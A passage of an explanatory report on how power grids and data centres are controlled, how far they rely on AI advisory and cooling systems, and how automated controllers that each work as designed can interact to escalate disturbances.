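# AI control of power grids and data centres, and the risk of automated escalation

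## How are power grids and data centres controlled, and what is automated escalation?

A power grid connects generators to consumers through a shared network of lines and transformers. A data centre houses servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running, and the largest are among the biggest single consumers on any grid. Automatic systems control both because many decisions have to be made faster than a person could make them. Most follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI).

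Automated escalation happens when automatic systems that share a grid or a computing network react to one another in ways that make a disturbance worse. For example, one device disconnects, and a second detects the disconnection as a fault and responds. The disturbance can grow before anyone in a control room has worked out what started it. The likelihood of escalation depends on what the systems control, how fast each one acts and how much each can do without human approval.

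### Balance, frequency and voltage

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The grid's frequency shows whether they match. Alternating current cycles 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe, and this rate follows the speed of the large generators, which spin in step across a grid. When consumers draw more power than steam, gas or water is feeding into the generators, the difference comes from the generators' kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of power speeds them up and raises the frequency.

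Engineers call the energy stored in that rotation inertia. It determines how quickly frequency moves after a sudden shortage or surplus:

rate of change of frequency = nominal frequency × power imbalance ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

The formula divides by 2 because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a machine that gives up 1% of its energy loses only about 0.5% of its speed. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) works through an example in which thirty identical 1,000-megawatt (MW) generators together supply 30,000 MW of demand. When one generator fails, the other 29 hold about 115 gigawatt-seconds of energy (a gigawatt-second is one gigawatt delivered for one second). The formula gives a fall in frequency of 60 × 1 ÷ (2 × 115), or 0.26 hertz per second. In most of the United States, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 59.5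 hertz, so this grid has about two seconds to respond. If a data centre drawing 1,000 MW disconnected from the same grid, frequency would rise at about the same rate.

The formula holds only for the first moments. Motors draw less power as they slow, and generators begin to respond, which is why NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and Bulk Power System Reliability Needs* (2020) treats any extrapolation from it as rough. (NERC is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids.)

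The Texas grid has less margin than most. Its operator, ERCOT, plans for the loss of the two largest generating units at once, 2,805 MW in all, according to its white paper *Inertia* (2018, last revised December 2024). Some large industrial customers accept payment to let relays disconnect them when frequency falls to 59.7 hertz. The relays need 0.416 seconds to act, and involuntary disconnections start at 59.3 hertz, so the grid needs enough inertia for the fall from 59.7 to 59.3 hertz to take at least that long. ERCOT's simulations put the minimum at 99 gigawatt-seconds, which it rounds up to 100. The lowest level it had recorded was 109 gigawatt-seconds, in March 2021. Wind, solar and battery plants add no inertia of this kind, since they connect through power electronics and have no mass spinning in step with the grid. Denholm and colleagues point out that the same electronics can respond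 many times faster than a steam valve, so a grid that uses them well needs less inertia.

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment. Unlike frequency, which is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, voltage varies from place to place. A short circuit on a transmission line lowers it sharply nearby but hardly at all a few hundred kilometres away. Most such dips last a fraction of a second, until a breaker isolates the faulty line. They make lights flicker, but server equipment is more sensitive, and its response can affect the grid more than the dip itself does.

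### The layers of grid control

Several layers of control keep frequency and voltage within limits. The table lists them by speed. The time frames in every row but the first come from NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021).

| Layer | Time frame | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection systems | Milliseconds to about half a second | Relays that open circuit breakers at preset readings |
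| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning machines, by giving up energy |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors on generators; loads that respond to frequency |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Automatic generation control; dispatchers |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Reserves, dispatch and control-room staff |

Protection systems disconnect equipment when a reading goes outside set limits. Some protect the grid as a whole, such as the relays that disconnect customers in blocks as frequency drops. Others protect a single generator or line, and their settings do not depend on what the rest of the grid needs at that moment.

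A governor works like a car's cruise control. It senses a change in frequency and opens or closes a valve. Its sensitivity, called droop, is typically 5%, meaning that a 5% fall in frequency (3 hertz) would call for the generator's full output, and a 0.3 hertz fall would call for a tenth of it. Valves and turbines take time to respond. Denholm and colleagues give typical rates of 0.3% to 2% of a plant's capacity per second. Governors stop the fall, but they don't bring frequency back to 60 hertz.

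That job belongs to automatic generation control, software in a control centre that collects measurements every two to six seconds and sends plants signals to raise or lower output. On a grid with several operators, each operator's software steers by a quantity called area control error. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, it is:

area control error = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

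B is the area's share of the duty to support frequency, written as a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. NERC gives the example of an area with a B of −50 that has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is taking 310 MW, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second adds 5, so the error is −5 and the area should generate 5 MW more, even though frequency is already high. A controller that responded only to frequency would cut output instead, so two controllers on the same grid can call for opposite actions even when each is correct by its own measure.

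Dispatch and markets determine which plants run and how much each produces. Control-room staff oversee the whole system but do little in the first seconds of an emergency. They influence the outcome earlier, by preparing the grid before trouble starts. For instance, ERCOT's operators monitor conditions closely once inertia drops below 120 gigawatt-seconds. Below 105 gigawatt-seconds, they bring more generators online, some of which may need up to an hour to start.

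### Inside a data centre

A data centre has its own fast layer, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of batteries and switchgear that keep the servers running when grid voltage fails. The American Public Power Association, in an account of a NERC incident review, describes UPS systems that take over instantly when a disturbance occurs. This protects the servers, but the grid suddenly loses a large customer. Ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance, is therefore important. CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar May 21 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the US committee of an international association of grid engineers, identifies the UPS or rectifier as the part of concern. Designers typically follow the ITIC curve, an industry chart of how deep a voltage dip computer equipment should tolerate and for how long. However, UPS layouts and their responses to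 the same dip differ from site to site.

Cooling is the next fastest to respond. Chillers, pumps and fans are also sensitive to voltage, and densely packed servers overheat within minutes without them. Two layers of software sit above the machinery. A job scheduler assigns computing tasks to machines and restarts them elsewhere when a machine fails. Traffic-directing software spreads users' requests across servers and sites, and stops sending them to any server that fails a health check. Both can move a great deal of work, and its electricity demand, in seconds.

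Data centre controls and grid controls therefore affect each other, even though no common controller runs both. CIGRE USNC notes that a change to code, firmware or compilers can alter a data centre's power demand, and that running trained AI models gives a steadier load than other AI work. Large new loads can change rapidly, drop suddenly or oscillate, which limits what grid operators can do in real time, according to *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. In that announcement, Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, presents guidance that a NERC working group published in May 2026. A software engineer who changes how a large job runs may never learn that a generator a hundred kilometres away had to adjust its output in response.

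### Who decides, and with how much authority

Four kinds of decision-maker control power grids and data centres. The first is a fixed rule, which ties a reading to an action, such as opening a breaker when the frequency falls below 59.5 hertz. Relays and governors work this way, and an engineer can read the rule and predict the result. The second is mathematical optimisation, which searches for the best set of decisions under stated constraints. Dispatch software, for example, chooses each plant's output to minimise total cost while matching total output to expected demand and keeping every line within its limit. The result may surprise people, but they can inspect the objective and the constraints.

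Machine learning models learn their behaviour from data. A model trained on years of weather and electricity consumption data can forecast the next day's demand very well, but nobody can list in advance all the conditions under which it will be wrong. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools, often with a large language model choosing each step. Developers usually build some randomness into these language models, so an agent may act differently when the same situation recurs.

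The word "AI" blurs these differences. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies, counts even algorithmic calculation as an AI technique, though it concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, turbines and pumps. A narrower meaning of AI, limited to machine learning and agents, is more useful here, because the broad one would make any blackout in which a relay operated incorrectly an AI failure. Under the narrower meaning, most documented failures are not AI failures. The agencies place predictive machine learning mainly in the operational layers and language models mainly in business systems,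 and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

How much a system may do by itself is separate from how it reaches its decisions. Software for a large grid battery, for example, might only advise operators, showing them a forecast and a suggested charging plan that they are free to ignore. With a human in the loop, the software proposes a particular action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, it charges and discharges the battery by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With full autonomy, it runs the battery without anyone watching.

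Relays have had full autonomy for decades because people cannot react in time. Time also limits what a human on the loop can achieve. A person with a stop button has no real part in a decision to shed load within two seconds, but may have a large part when software is rescheduling plants over the next hour. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them", and advise owners to limit such control unless a human is in the loop. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that grid operators are sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions and prefer it as an adviser. Staff who lean on AI advice can still lose the skill to run equipment manually and may miss whatever the AI misses, and their approval means little if they have no independent way to judge the advice.

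### Escalation, disputes and three ways they start

Automated escalation is a chain in which automated systems respond to each other's actions and enlarge a disturbance faster than people can intervene. A single relay that trips wrongly is only a malfunction. Governors and generation control respond to each other all day, but this is ordinary good control because it makes disturbances smaller. A cascade, in which each failure overloads or trips the next, is not always automated escalation because it may unfold slowly enough for operators to stop it.

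Automated systems are in dispute when they push the same resource towards incompatible states or treat each other's actions as faults or attacks. Some disputes are merely wasteful, as when a heater and an air conditioner run in the same room. Escalation can also happen without a dispute, because devices with identical settings can do damage by all acting at once.

Automated escalation can start when controllers make conflicting corrections. NERC cautions that faster response is not always better, because fast-acting resources can "bounce" in opposite directions. Each responds to a slightly old measurement and overshoots, which creates a new error for the other to correct. Something similar could happen in a data centre if one controller slows the servers to save power and the job scheduler responds to late jobs by starting them on more machines, which raises power demand again.

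Cases in which many devices respond identically at the same moment are better documented. NERC reports that during a large disturbance in the United Kingdom on 9 August 2019, about 350 MW of small generators disconnected because their protection systems detected that the grid's frequency was changing too fast. Each device followed its setting, and the grid lost their output when it was already in difficulty.

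A milder interaction between automated devices happens every minute. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) found a ripple with a period of exactly one minute in the frequency of nine grids around the world. On a research campus at Jülich in Germany, power demand had the same rhythm, but only at transformers that served an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Current at the battery terminals of one UPS spiked once a minute, and the manufacturer confirmed that the unit was testing itself. In the Nordic grid, the ripple regularly exceeds a hundredth of a hertz and triggers reserves, because the rules there let them respond to any deviation, however small. Batteries that protect computers are making power plants respond, with fixed rules on both sides and no AI. This isn't escalation, because the disturbance stays small, but it shows that unrelated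 devices can act together just by following the clock. The evidence is strongest for the campus and more circumstantial elsewhere, and Hartmann and colleagues don't rule out other contributors, since a smart baking oven they measured also had regular peaks.

Actions misread as attacks are the most speculative of the three. Security software looks for unusual behaviour, and a controller in an emergency may send more commands in a minute than it normally sends in a day. CISA and ASD's ACSC list autonomous defence of OT among the possible uses of AI, and warn separately that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime. Together, these points suggest that a defence tool with authority to act on its own alarms could cut off the controller that was correcting the disturbance. Other systems would then detect the loss of the controller and respond to it. The mistake would also be hard to spot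 from inside the system, because a controller that suddenly stops communicating looks like further evidence of an intruder.

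## How far do grids and data centres already rely on AI decisions, and could people run them without AI?

In late 2026, AI mostly advises the people who run power grids, while in some data centres it controls the cooling equipment directly. People could still run nearly all of these grids and data centres without AI, but doing so would take more staff time, use more energy or slow down computing.

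An organisation relies on a tool when it uses the tool and could not do without it. A control room that consults an AI forecast every hour relies on it very little if staff could return to last year's method in minutes, but completely if the only people who knew that method have retired. So for each AI system, it matters who can override it and what takes over when it is off.

### Forecasts and advice on the grid

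Forecasting is a common use of AI on the grid. Utilities already forecast weather and electricity demand with deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on AI-driven forecasts. Forecasts affect the grid indirectly, through the software that decides which plants to start for the next day. A bad forecast can leave the grid short of plants that need hours to warm up. Dispatchers can correct a forecast by hand. If the model is unavailable, they can use an older statistical method or the demand from a similar day, and hold larger reserves to cover the extra error.

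The most developed AI advisory system is Genie, which the software company OATI built with the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) to speed up the review of outage requests. CAISO runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines must tell CAISO when they want to take equipment out of service, and staff check each request because a mistake carries through into later market and reliability studies. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Khuhro, an OATI executive, reports more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing a day's outages takes around 40 hours of analysts' time.

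Genie divides the job among several AI agents. One writes a nightly report that flags anomalies in the next day's requests. It checks more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start their day. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors critical outages continuously and alerts staff when conditions change.

CAISO's staff still make the decisions. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, described the tool during its 2025 pilot as a co-pilot whose suggestions would remain advisory, and Khuhro reports that reviewers kept final authority when it went into production. If Genie stopped working, analysts would go back to checking requests by hand. Forty hours is a day's work for five people, and CAISO still employs people who know how to do it.

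Two years earlier, control rooms had little AI of this kind to switch off. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *eGridGPT*, a report from a Department of Energy laboratory, that operators still made most decisions because decision-support technology was not yet advanced enough for control rooms. Operators relied on experience, memory and two kinds of conventional software, one for monitoring and switching equipment and one for calculating the state of the grid. In the eGridGPT design, a language model would suggest actions and test them in a simulated copy of the grid, but could not carry them out. A human operator would make the final decision, partly because software cannot be legally accountable. CAISO's system has made the report's judgement about the technology out of date, but the normal arrangement is still the one it proposed, in which software suggests actions and a human decides.

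*Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* gives the example of GridOptions, a tool used at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany. It gives operators context and recommendations, and they choose what to do. Without it, they would have to work out for themselves how to relieve overloaded lines. That is harder when wind and solar output changes quickly, but it is still part of their job.

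Other tools are further from daily operation. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a language model that coordinates a group of agents. One schedules generation, and another simulates hurricanes from weather forecasts to find equipment that might fail. Established engineering software, not the language model, produces the numbers. Researchers tried GridMind with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and it consistently gave correct results. The trials used standard grid models, so no grid operator depends on GridMind yet.

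At Duke Energy, AI agents help engineers study whether the grid can accept new power plants. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the agents, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) manages, cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. Duke's engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. Without the agents, the queue of projects would move more slowly, but the grid would continue to supply power.

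The Department of Energy is now paying for much more work of this sort through the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up American research with AI. On 22 July, DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reported nearly 300 projects in the first round. Several of the grid projects concern planning. In one, an Arizona State University team will build a tool to assess thousands of scenarios for demand and extreme weather, according to T&D World's *DOE Selects ASU to Lead Genesis Mission Project for Grid Resilience Initiative*. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project from a later round to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, to show where the grid could take new loads.

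Genesis awards to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cover grid operations as well as planning (PNNL, 2026). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports funding for tools that support operators in real time, and the projects include the Scalable Agentic Grid Engine from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. These awards are only months old, so they are better evidence of the Department's aims than of present reliance on AI. Under EPRI's plan for future control rooms, as Khuhro summarises it, AI would progress from interpreting alarms to dispatching generators, switching lines and restoring power, with a human in the loop and manual control preserved.

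### Batteries and flexible demand

Software has more freedom in battery trading. A large battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and in some markets the price changes every five minutes. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, uses machine learning and mathematical optimisation to forecast prices and submit bids for the owner. The owner sets limits and can take back the bidding, which keeps a human on the loop. The grid operator has a separate check, because its dispatch software decides which bids to accept and its staff can order a battery to charge or discharge differently in an emergency.

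If the bidding software fails, traders can enter bids by hand or leave the battery on a fixed schedule. The battery's protection system keeps working either way. If only one battery is affected, the loss is mostly money, but a grid that expects thousands of megawatts of batteries to discharge after sunset also needs them to be charged by then.

Utility Dive lists flexible demand, meaning electricity use that can move to another hour, among the present uses of deep learning. It also lists aggregation, in which software makes many small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, behave like one power plant. A householder can override a thermostat, but no control room could telephone fifty thousand householders in ten minutes, so people could not realistically run the whole fleet by hand. If the software stops, each device returns to its own settings. Many could do so at once, changing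 demand in a way the grid operator had not planned.

Utilities can also use flexibility in place of equipment. Utility Dive reports that Portland General Electric in Oregon has invested in AI-powered flexibility so that it can connect data centres sooner. If software trims demand in the worst hours, a utility may be able to connect a customer before it has built enough lines or plants to serve everyone at the annual peak. Such a utility could switch the software off on an ordinary day without anyone noticing, but doing so on the hottest afternoon of the year might force it to disconnect customers.

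### Cooling in data centres

Google's data centres moved from AI advice to AI control in two years, and their operators wanted the change. In 2016 the company introduced a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

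*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced it. Every five minutes, cloud software takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions, picks the most efficient remaining action that meets its safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. A local controller checks the instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can switch the plant from AI control back to conventional rules at any time.

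The extra energy needed to return to the conventional rules rose quickly. At launch the AI system used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the site's historical average, and about nine months later it used around 30% less. If the conventional rules perform as they did before, switching off the AI would have raised energy use for cooling by about 14% at launch (1 ÷ 0.88) and by 43% nine months later (1 ÷ 0.70). This increase grew because the AI improved while the rules stayed the same. Returning to them remained just as safe.

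Other companies have followed. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports savings in energy and water from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, here using a simulator. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from Uptime Institute, which inspects and rates data centres, finds that the use of AI for cooling is growing but warns that the published savings are hard to compare and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

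A newer system acts much faster, which leaves people less time to intervene. Servers that train AI models can jump from idle to full power simultaneously within seconds. Conventional controllers for liquid cooling react only after the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes, so operators keep the coolant colder than necessary as a buffer. Phaidra (2026), a company that makes AI controls for data centres, describes an agent that monitors the servers' power draw instead and adjusts the cooling before the heat reaches the coolant, which cuts the delay to under ten seconds. In tests at working data centres, the agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, is extending the agent across its liquid-cooled data centres.

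Phaidra does not explain how staff override the agent or what takes over if it stops. The obvious fallback is the conventional controller, which would work if the site had kept its buffer. But the agent's commercial appeal is that operators can run warmer coolant and use the power they save for more servers. A site that has done both no longer has the buffer that the slower controller needs. If the agent stopped there, the processors would slow down to avoid overheating, so customers would lose computing speed before any hardware was lost. Operators could also cool the water again or move work elsewhere if they had a few minutes' warning. Of the deployments described here, this one comes closest to full reliance on AI, because of a change to the plant rather than any new authority for the AI.

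Most data-centre operators are more cautious. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 31% of respondents said they would trust AI to control equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes, Dubie reports in Network World. Trust has hardly changed since 2025, when the figures, published in IEEE Spectrum, were about one in three and 14%. The share who see a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI fell from 51% to 40%, according to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026*. Uptime thinks this is probably a reaction to repeated reports of AI mistakes in other business settings.

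### Has the 2024 forecast held?

In 2024 the Department of Energy judged that AI was unlikely to control the grid autonomously in the near term. That has held true for grid control rooms. At CAISO and TenneT, AI prepares information for the people who make the decisions. Utilities are still working out how to tell whether an AI product is fit for use in a control room. More than 25 organisations, including the grid operators PJM and MISO, have joined an EPRI initiative to write a common risk framework and an open-source toolkit for that purpose, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Their need for these tools suggests that AI does not already run their grids.

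The forecast is less reliable for equipment connected to the grid. By 2024, Google's AI had been adjusting cooling equipment for years, and software was already placing electricity market bids for batteries without a trader approving each one. Both affect how much power flows and when, though neither controls the grid.

There is a good case that grids and data centres rely only lightly on AI decisions. Operators can ignore the advisory tools, the documented fallbacks are ordinary ones, and most data-centre staff in the survey were unwilling to let AI take control. Switching off any of the deployments described here would not by itself black out a region.

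Reliance may also be growing where outsiders cannot easily see it. CAISO's system went from prototype to production in about a year. Uptime notes that the few organisations with experience of specialised AI in data centres are reluctant to publish results, for fear of helping competitors. The survey is also a poor guide to where AI control is spreading, because it counts respondents rather than computing capacity. Only about one in seven respondents had any racks above 50 kilowatts, the very dense kind that AI work needs. A few companies with enormous sites could hand their cooling to AI without changing the survey's results by a percentage point. On the grid side, New York's utility regulator has ordered companies to list every AI system they use, which suggests that it did not already know what they were using.

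Software that only advises can also end up making decisions without any change in the rules. If reviewers stop checking every request with equal care and check only the ones that Genie flags, the software has in effect approved the rest. Khuhro reports how much time Genie saves, but not how often reviewers overrule it or find a problem that it missed. Those two rates would be better evidence of how much reviewers rely on Genie than the statement that people keep final authority.

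Present evidence suggests that grid control rooms rely little on AI decisions and that people could run them without AI. This is already doubtful for the newest AI data centres, where fast controllers let owners remove the operating margin that made slower control adequate.

### What happened when people had to take over

The Northeast blackout of 14 August 2003, which had nothing to do with AI, shows how people can fail to take over even when they have the time and the means. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., a software fault stopped the alarm program at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The joint US–Canadian task force found that operators did not realise it had stopped and took the absence of alarms to mean that the system was healthy. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and tripped. Neighbouring utilities phoned to report signs of trouble. FirstEnergy's computer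 staff knew that servers had failed, but they did not tell the operators that the alarms were out.

Just before 4:06 a fourth major line tripped, starting a cascade that spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes and cut power to some 50 million people. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line tripped could have prevented the cascade. Operators had nearly two hours to do this after the alarm failure, and they didn't need the alarm program to disconnect customers, but they didn't know it was necessary.

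This matters for AI that sorts alarms. EPRI (2026) offers utilities a trial of a tool called aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks them by urgency. That could help greatly during a storm, when thousands of alarms can arrive together. A utility can guard against a repeat of the 2003 failure with a simple program that checks whether the alarm software is still running. But that check would not catch an AI tool that ranks a critical alarm last, because the tool would still be running normally. Operators would need some other reason to look for the alarm. When the industry panel that Khuhro describes was asked about missed events, part of its answer was that people are a second line of defence, but in 2003 the operators were relying on alarms to alert them.

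On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control software of Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that let the control centres operate substations remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for months while they repaired the controls.

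The Ukrainian companies had crews within driving distance, breakers that could be closed by hand and employees who knew how to do it. They were also restoring local distribution networks while the national grid around them kept running, so they did not have to balance generation and demand by hand. In a data centre where an AI agent adjusts the cooling flow every few seconds, staff could set the valves to a safe position and reduce the servers' workload, but they could not make the agent's adjustments themselves. "Manual operation" of such a system means running simpler automation with people choosing the settings.

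### Would people notice bad advice, and would they still know what to do?

People who use an automated aid may miss events it fails to report, and they may follow its advice even when other instruments contradict it. Psychologists call both mistakes automation bias, and much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that prompted them about events on their gauges and some without. When the computer failed to mention an event that both groups' gauges showed correctly, students with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

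Grid operators are trained professionals who usually work in teams, so these numbers do not apply directly to them. The closest grid study, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested a tool called ACAT. Its neural network recommends a series of actions to prevent an overload or voltage problem that would follow if a piece of equipment failed. Operators worked through scenarios with and without the tool while researchers assessed their performance, mental workload and trust. This design can show whether the tool helps, but researchers would have to plant harmful recommendations to measure how often operators follow them. No published experiment on grid operators seems to have done this and reported figures. This is a serious gap because nearly every deployment on the grid depends on a person to catch the AI's mistakes.

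Skill fades more slowly than attention. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls skill decay an often-overlooked risk in data centres, particularly as newer models are used in deeper operational decisions. By making the work simpler, the same tools may also let companies fill entry-level jobs faster, but new employees who have only worked with the AI will never have learned the manual skill. At CAISO, the daily checking, which is five people's work, is a fallback only while enough staff have done it without help. The risk is greatest some years after a tool is successfully introduced, when the experienced staff have left and nobody has had a reason to practise.

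Skill also helps only when people have time to use it. CAISO's staff have hours to question a finding about tomorrow's maintenance, but a cooling agent that responds in under ten seconds usually acts before anyone could read its proposal. With a system that fast, the useful decisions left to people are what limits to set beforehand and whether to switch it off.

### Shared vendors and the loop between grid and cloud

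Several of these projects depend on the same few suppliers. AWS manages the agents at Duke Energy. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that AWS is also supplying the cloud in which PNNL will test AI tools for grid operators facing storms and attacks. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* reports that Brookhaven is using AWS to develop a system that looks for places where large new loads could connect to the grid. If many control rooms adopted tools from one supplier, a single outage could disable them all at once. A faulty update would be worse in one respect, because the tools would keep running and give similar wrong advice to neighbouring operators, who could otherwise check each other's view of the grid. In 2003, neighbours' telephone calls gave FirstEnergy some of its best warnings, though its staff did not act on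 them in time.

A shared AI model can have the same effect even when each utility runs its own copy. Brookhaven's three-year project, for instance, brings together utilities, technology companies and New York's grid operator to develop one family of grid models. Pooling data should improve the models, but an error in one, say in how it handles a rare combination of storm and equipment failure, could affect every utility that uses it. For now, engineers use these models for planning and have months to find such an error with other software.

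The dependence on data centres can also become circular, because the data centres that run cloud-based grid software need power from the grid. Large data centres have batteries and diesel generators that can run them for hours or days, so a blackout doesn't shut them down at once. Problems are more likely in a long blackout, when fuel runs low or the communication links between the control room and the cloud lose power before the servers do. After a blackout, grid operators restart the network in steps, beginning with a few plants that can start without outside power. At each step they need to know which lines are undamaged and how much demand they are about to add. If the software that provides this information is in a data centre that has no power until the grid returns, operators must rely on whatever they have on site.

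With today's tools, losing the cloud would slow the restoration of power but not stop it, because the AI in control rooms is advisory and the conventional software remains. But cloud-based control-room applications are coming, and Khuhro reports that PNNL has pointed to ways to build them that comply with the North American security standards for critical grid systems. OATI hosts Genie in its own data centres, so Genie doesn't depend on a commercial cloud provider, but it still depends on a remote building that needs power and a working connection. EPRI is exploring a more independent arrangement, in which a utility runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own premises, using the same batteries and generators as the control room.

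## How can automated systems that each work as designed cause a failure together?

Engineers usually test a controller by itself, with everything around it behaving normally. When two controllers share equipment, each has to handle conditions created by the other, and neither test covered those conditions. Jeffrey Mogul called the bad results "emergent misbehavior" in a 2006 paper, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from its parts, and Mogul expected the unwanted kind to become more common as software grew more complex and interconnected. His examples were fairly mild. They mostly concern operating systems and networks that became slow or unfair, as John Rushby notes in *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI. Rushby thinks such failures are probably just unexpected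 rather than emergent.

The mechanisms described here support Rushby's answer, since each is easy to follow when both systems are considered together. They depend on how late and how strongly each system responds and on what information it lacks, and none of them requires AI.

### Two controllers correct the same error

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes a company that rents two virtual servers from a cloud provider. The company's load balancer, the software that divides users' requests between the servers, checks once a minute how quickly each server responded and sends more of the next minute's requests to the less busy one. The provider runs its own program, which the company doesn't know about. Also once a minute, this program speeds up processors that were too busy and slows down idle ones to save power.

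Suppose one of two servers is slightly too busy. The load balancer moves work away from it while the power program speeds it up. Either action alone would have fixed the problem, but together they leave the server with too little to do. A minute later both programs reverse their changes, more strongly than before. In Ford's account, the swings grow until all the traffic is moving back and forth between the two servers, which halves the system's capacity.

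The result depends heavily on how strongly each program responds. In an invented example, server 1 has 10% too much work for its speed, and each program corrects for the whole error in one step. The load balancer cuts the work to the normal level while the power program raises the speed by 10%, so the server now has only 91% of the work that suits its speed (1 ÷ 1.10). A minute later both programs correct for that, and the server is back at 110%. Either program alone would eliminate the error after a minute, but with both running it never disappears. If each program corrected for only half the error, together they would remove almost all of it in the first step.

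The failure also depends on timing. If the power program had taken its reading half a minute later, after the load balancer had acted, there would have been nothing to correct. Ford's two programs run on clocks that drift slightly, so sooner or later their timing lines up. He concedes that the example may be contrived and that developers might catch the problem in testing. The "bounce" between fast-acting grid resources that NERC warns of works in the same way.

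### Two controllers have opposed goals

Gentler settings would fix the problem with Ford's two programs because both are steering the server towards the right amount of work. Such settings help much less when programs have different goals. For example, 200 home batteries of 5 kilowatts (kW) each might share a transformer with a limit of 1,000 kW, while the households use 400 kW for other things. If the wind were strong and power were cheap, trading software would charge every battery, and the load would reach 1,400 kW.

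Suppose trading software charges batteries whenever power is cheap, and a controller at the transformer orders them to stop when the load passes 1,000 kW and lifts the order when it falls below 900 kW. Charging brings the load to 1,400 kW, so the controller stops it and the load drops to 400 kW. The controller then lifts the order, the batteries start charging again, and the load jumps back to 1,400 kW. This can continue for as long as the price stays low. The trading software has no reading from the transformer and the controller has no information about the price, so neither can predict what the other will do next.

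Waiting longer before lifting the order would slow the cycle but not end it. The way to end it is to decide which goal comes first, for example by letting the batteries share the 600 kW that the households leave free. This rule is easy to program, but only someone with authority over both systems could impose it, and it would reduce the battery owners' profit.

### Many controllers respond to one signal

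Those batteries were a problem partly because all 200 started at once. A larger example, again invented, shows how identical responses to a price can make a whole market unstable. Suppose the price of power rises by k dollars for each extra megawatt of demand, and N automated fleets of batteries and car chargers each cut demand by b megawatts for each dollar that the price rises. They act one step late, so in each step they respond to the price in the step before. When the price is above normal, the fleets together cut demand by b × N megawatts per dollar, and each of those megawatts lowers the price by k. Therefore:

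next price deviation = −k × b × N × present price deviation

The minus sign means a price that was too high will next be too low. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.5, each fleet adds 0.01 to the multiplier and the limit is 100 fleets. A disturbance dies away with fewer fleets than that and grows with more. The table shows how a price deviation of 5 dollars changes over time when the number of fleets is below the limit and when it is above.

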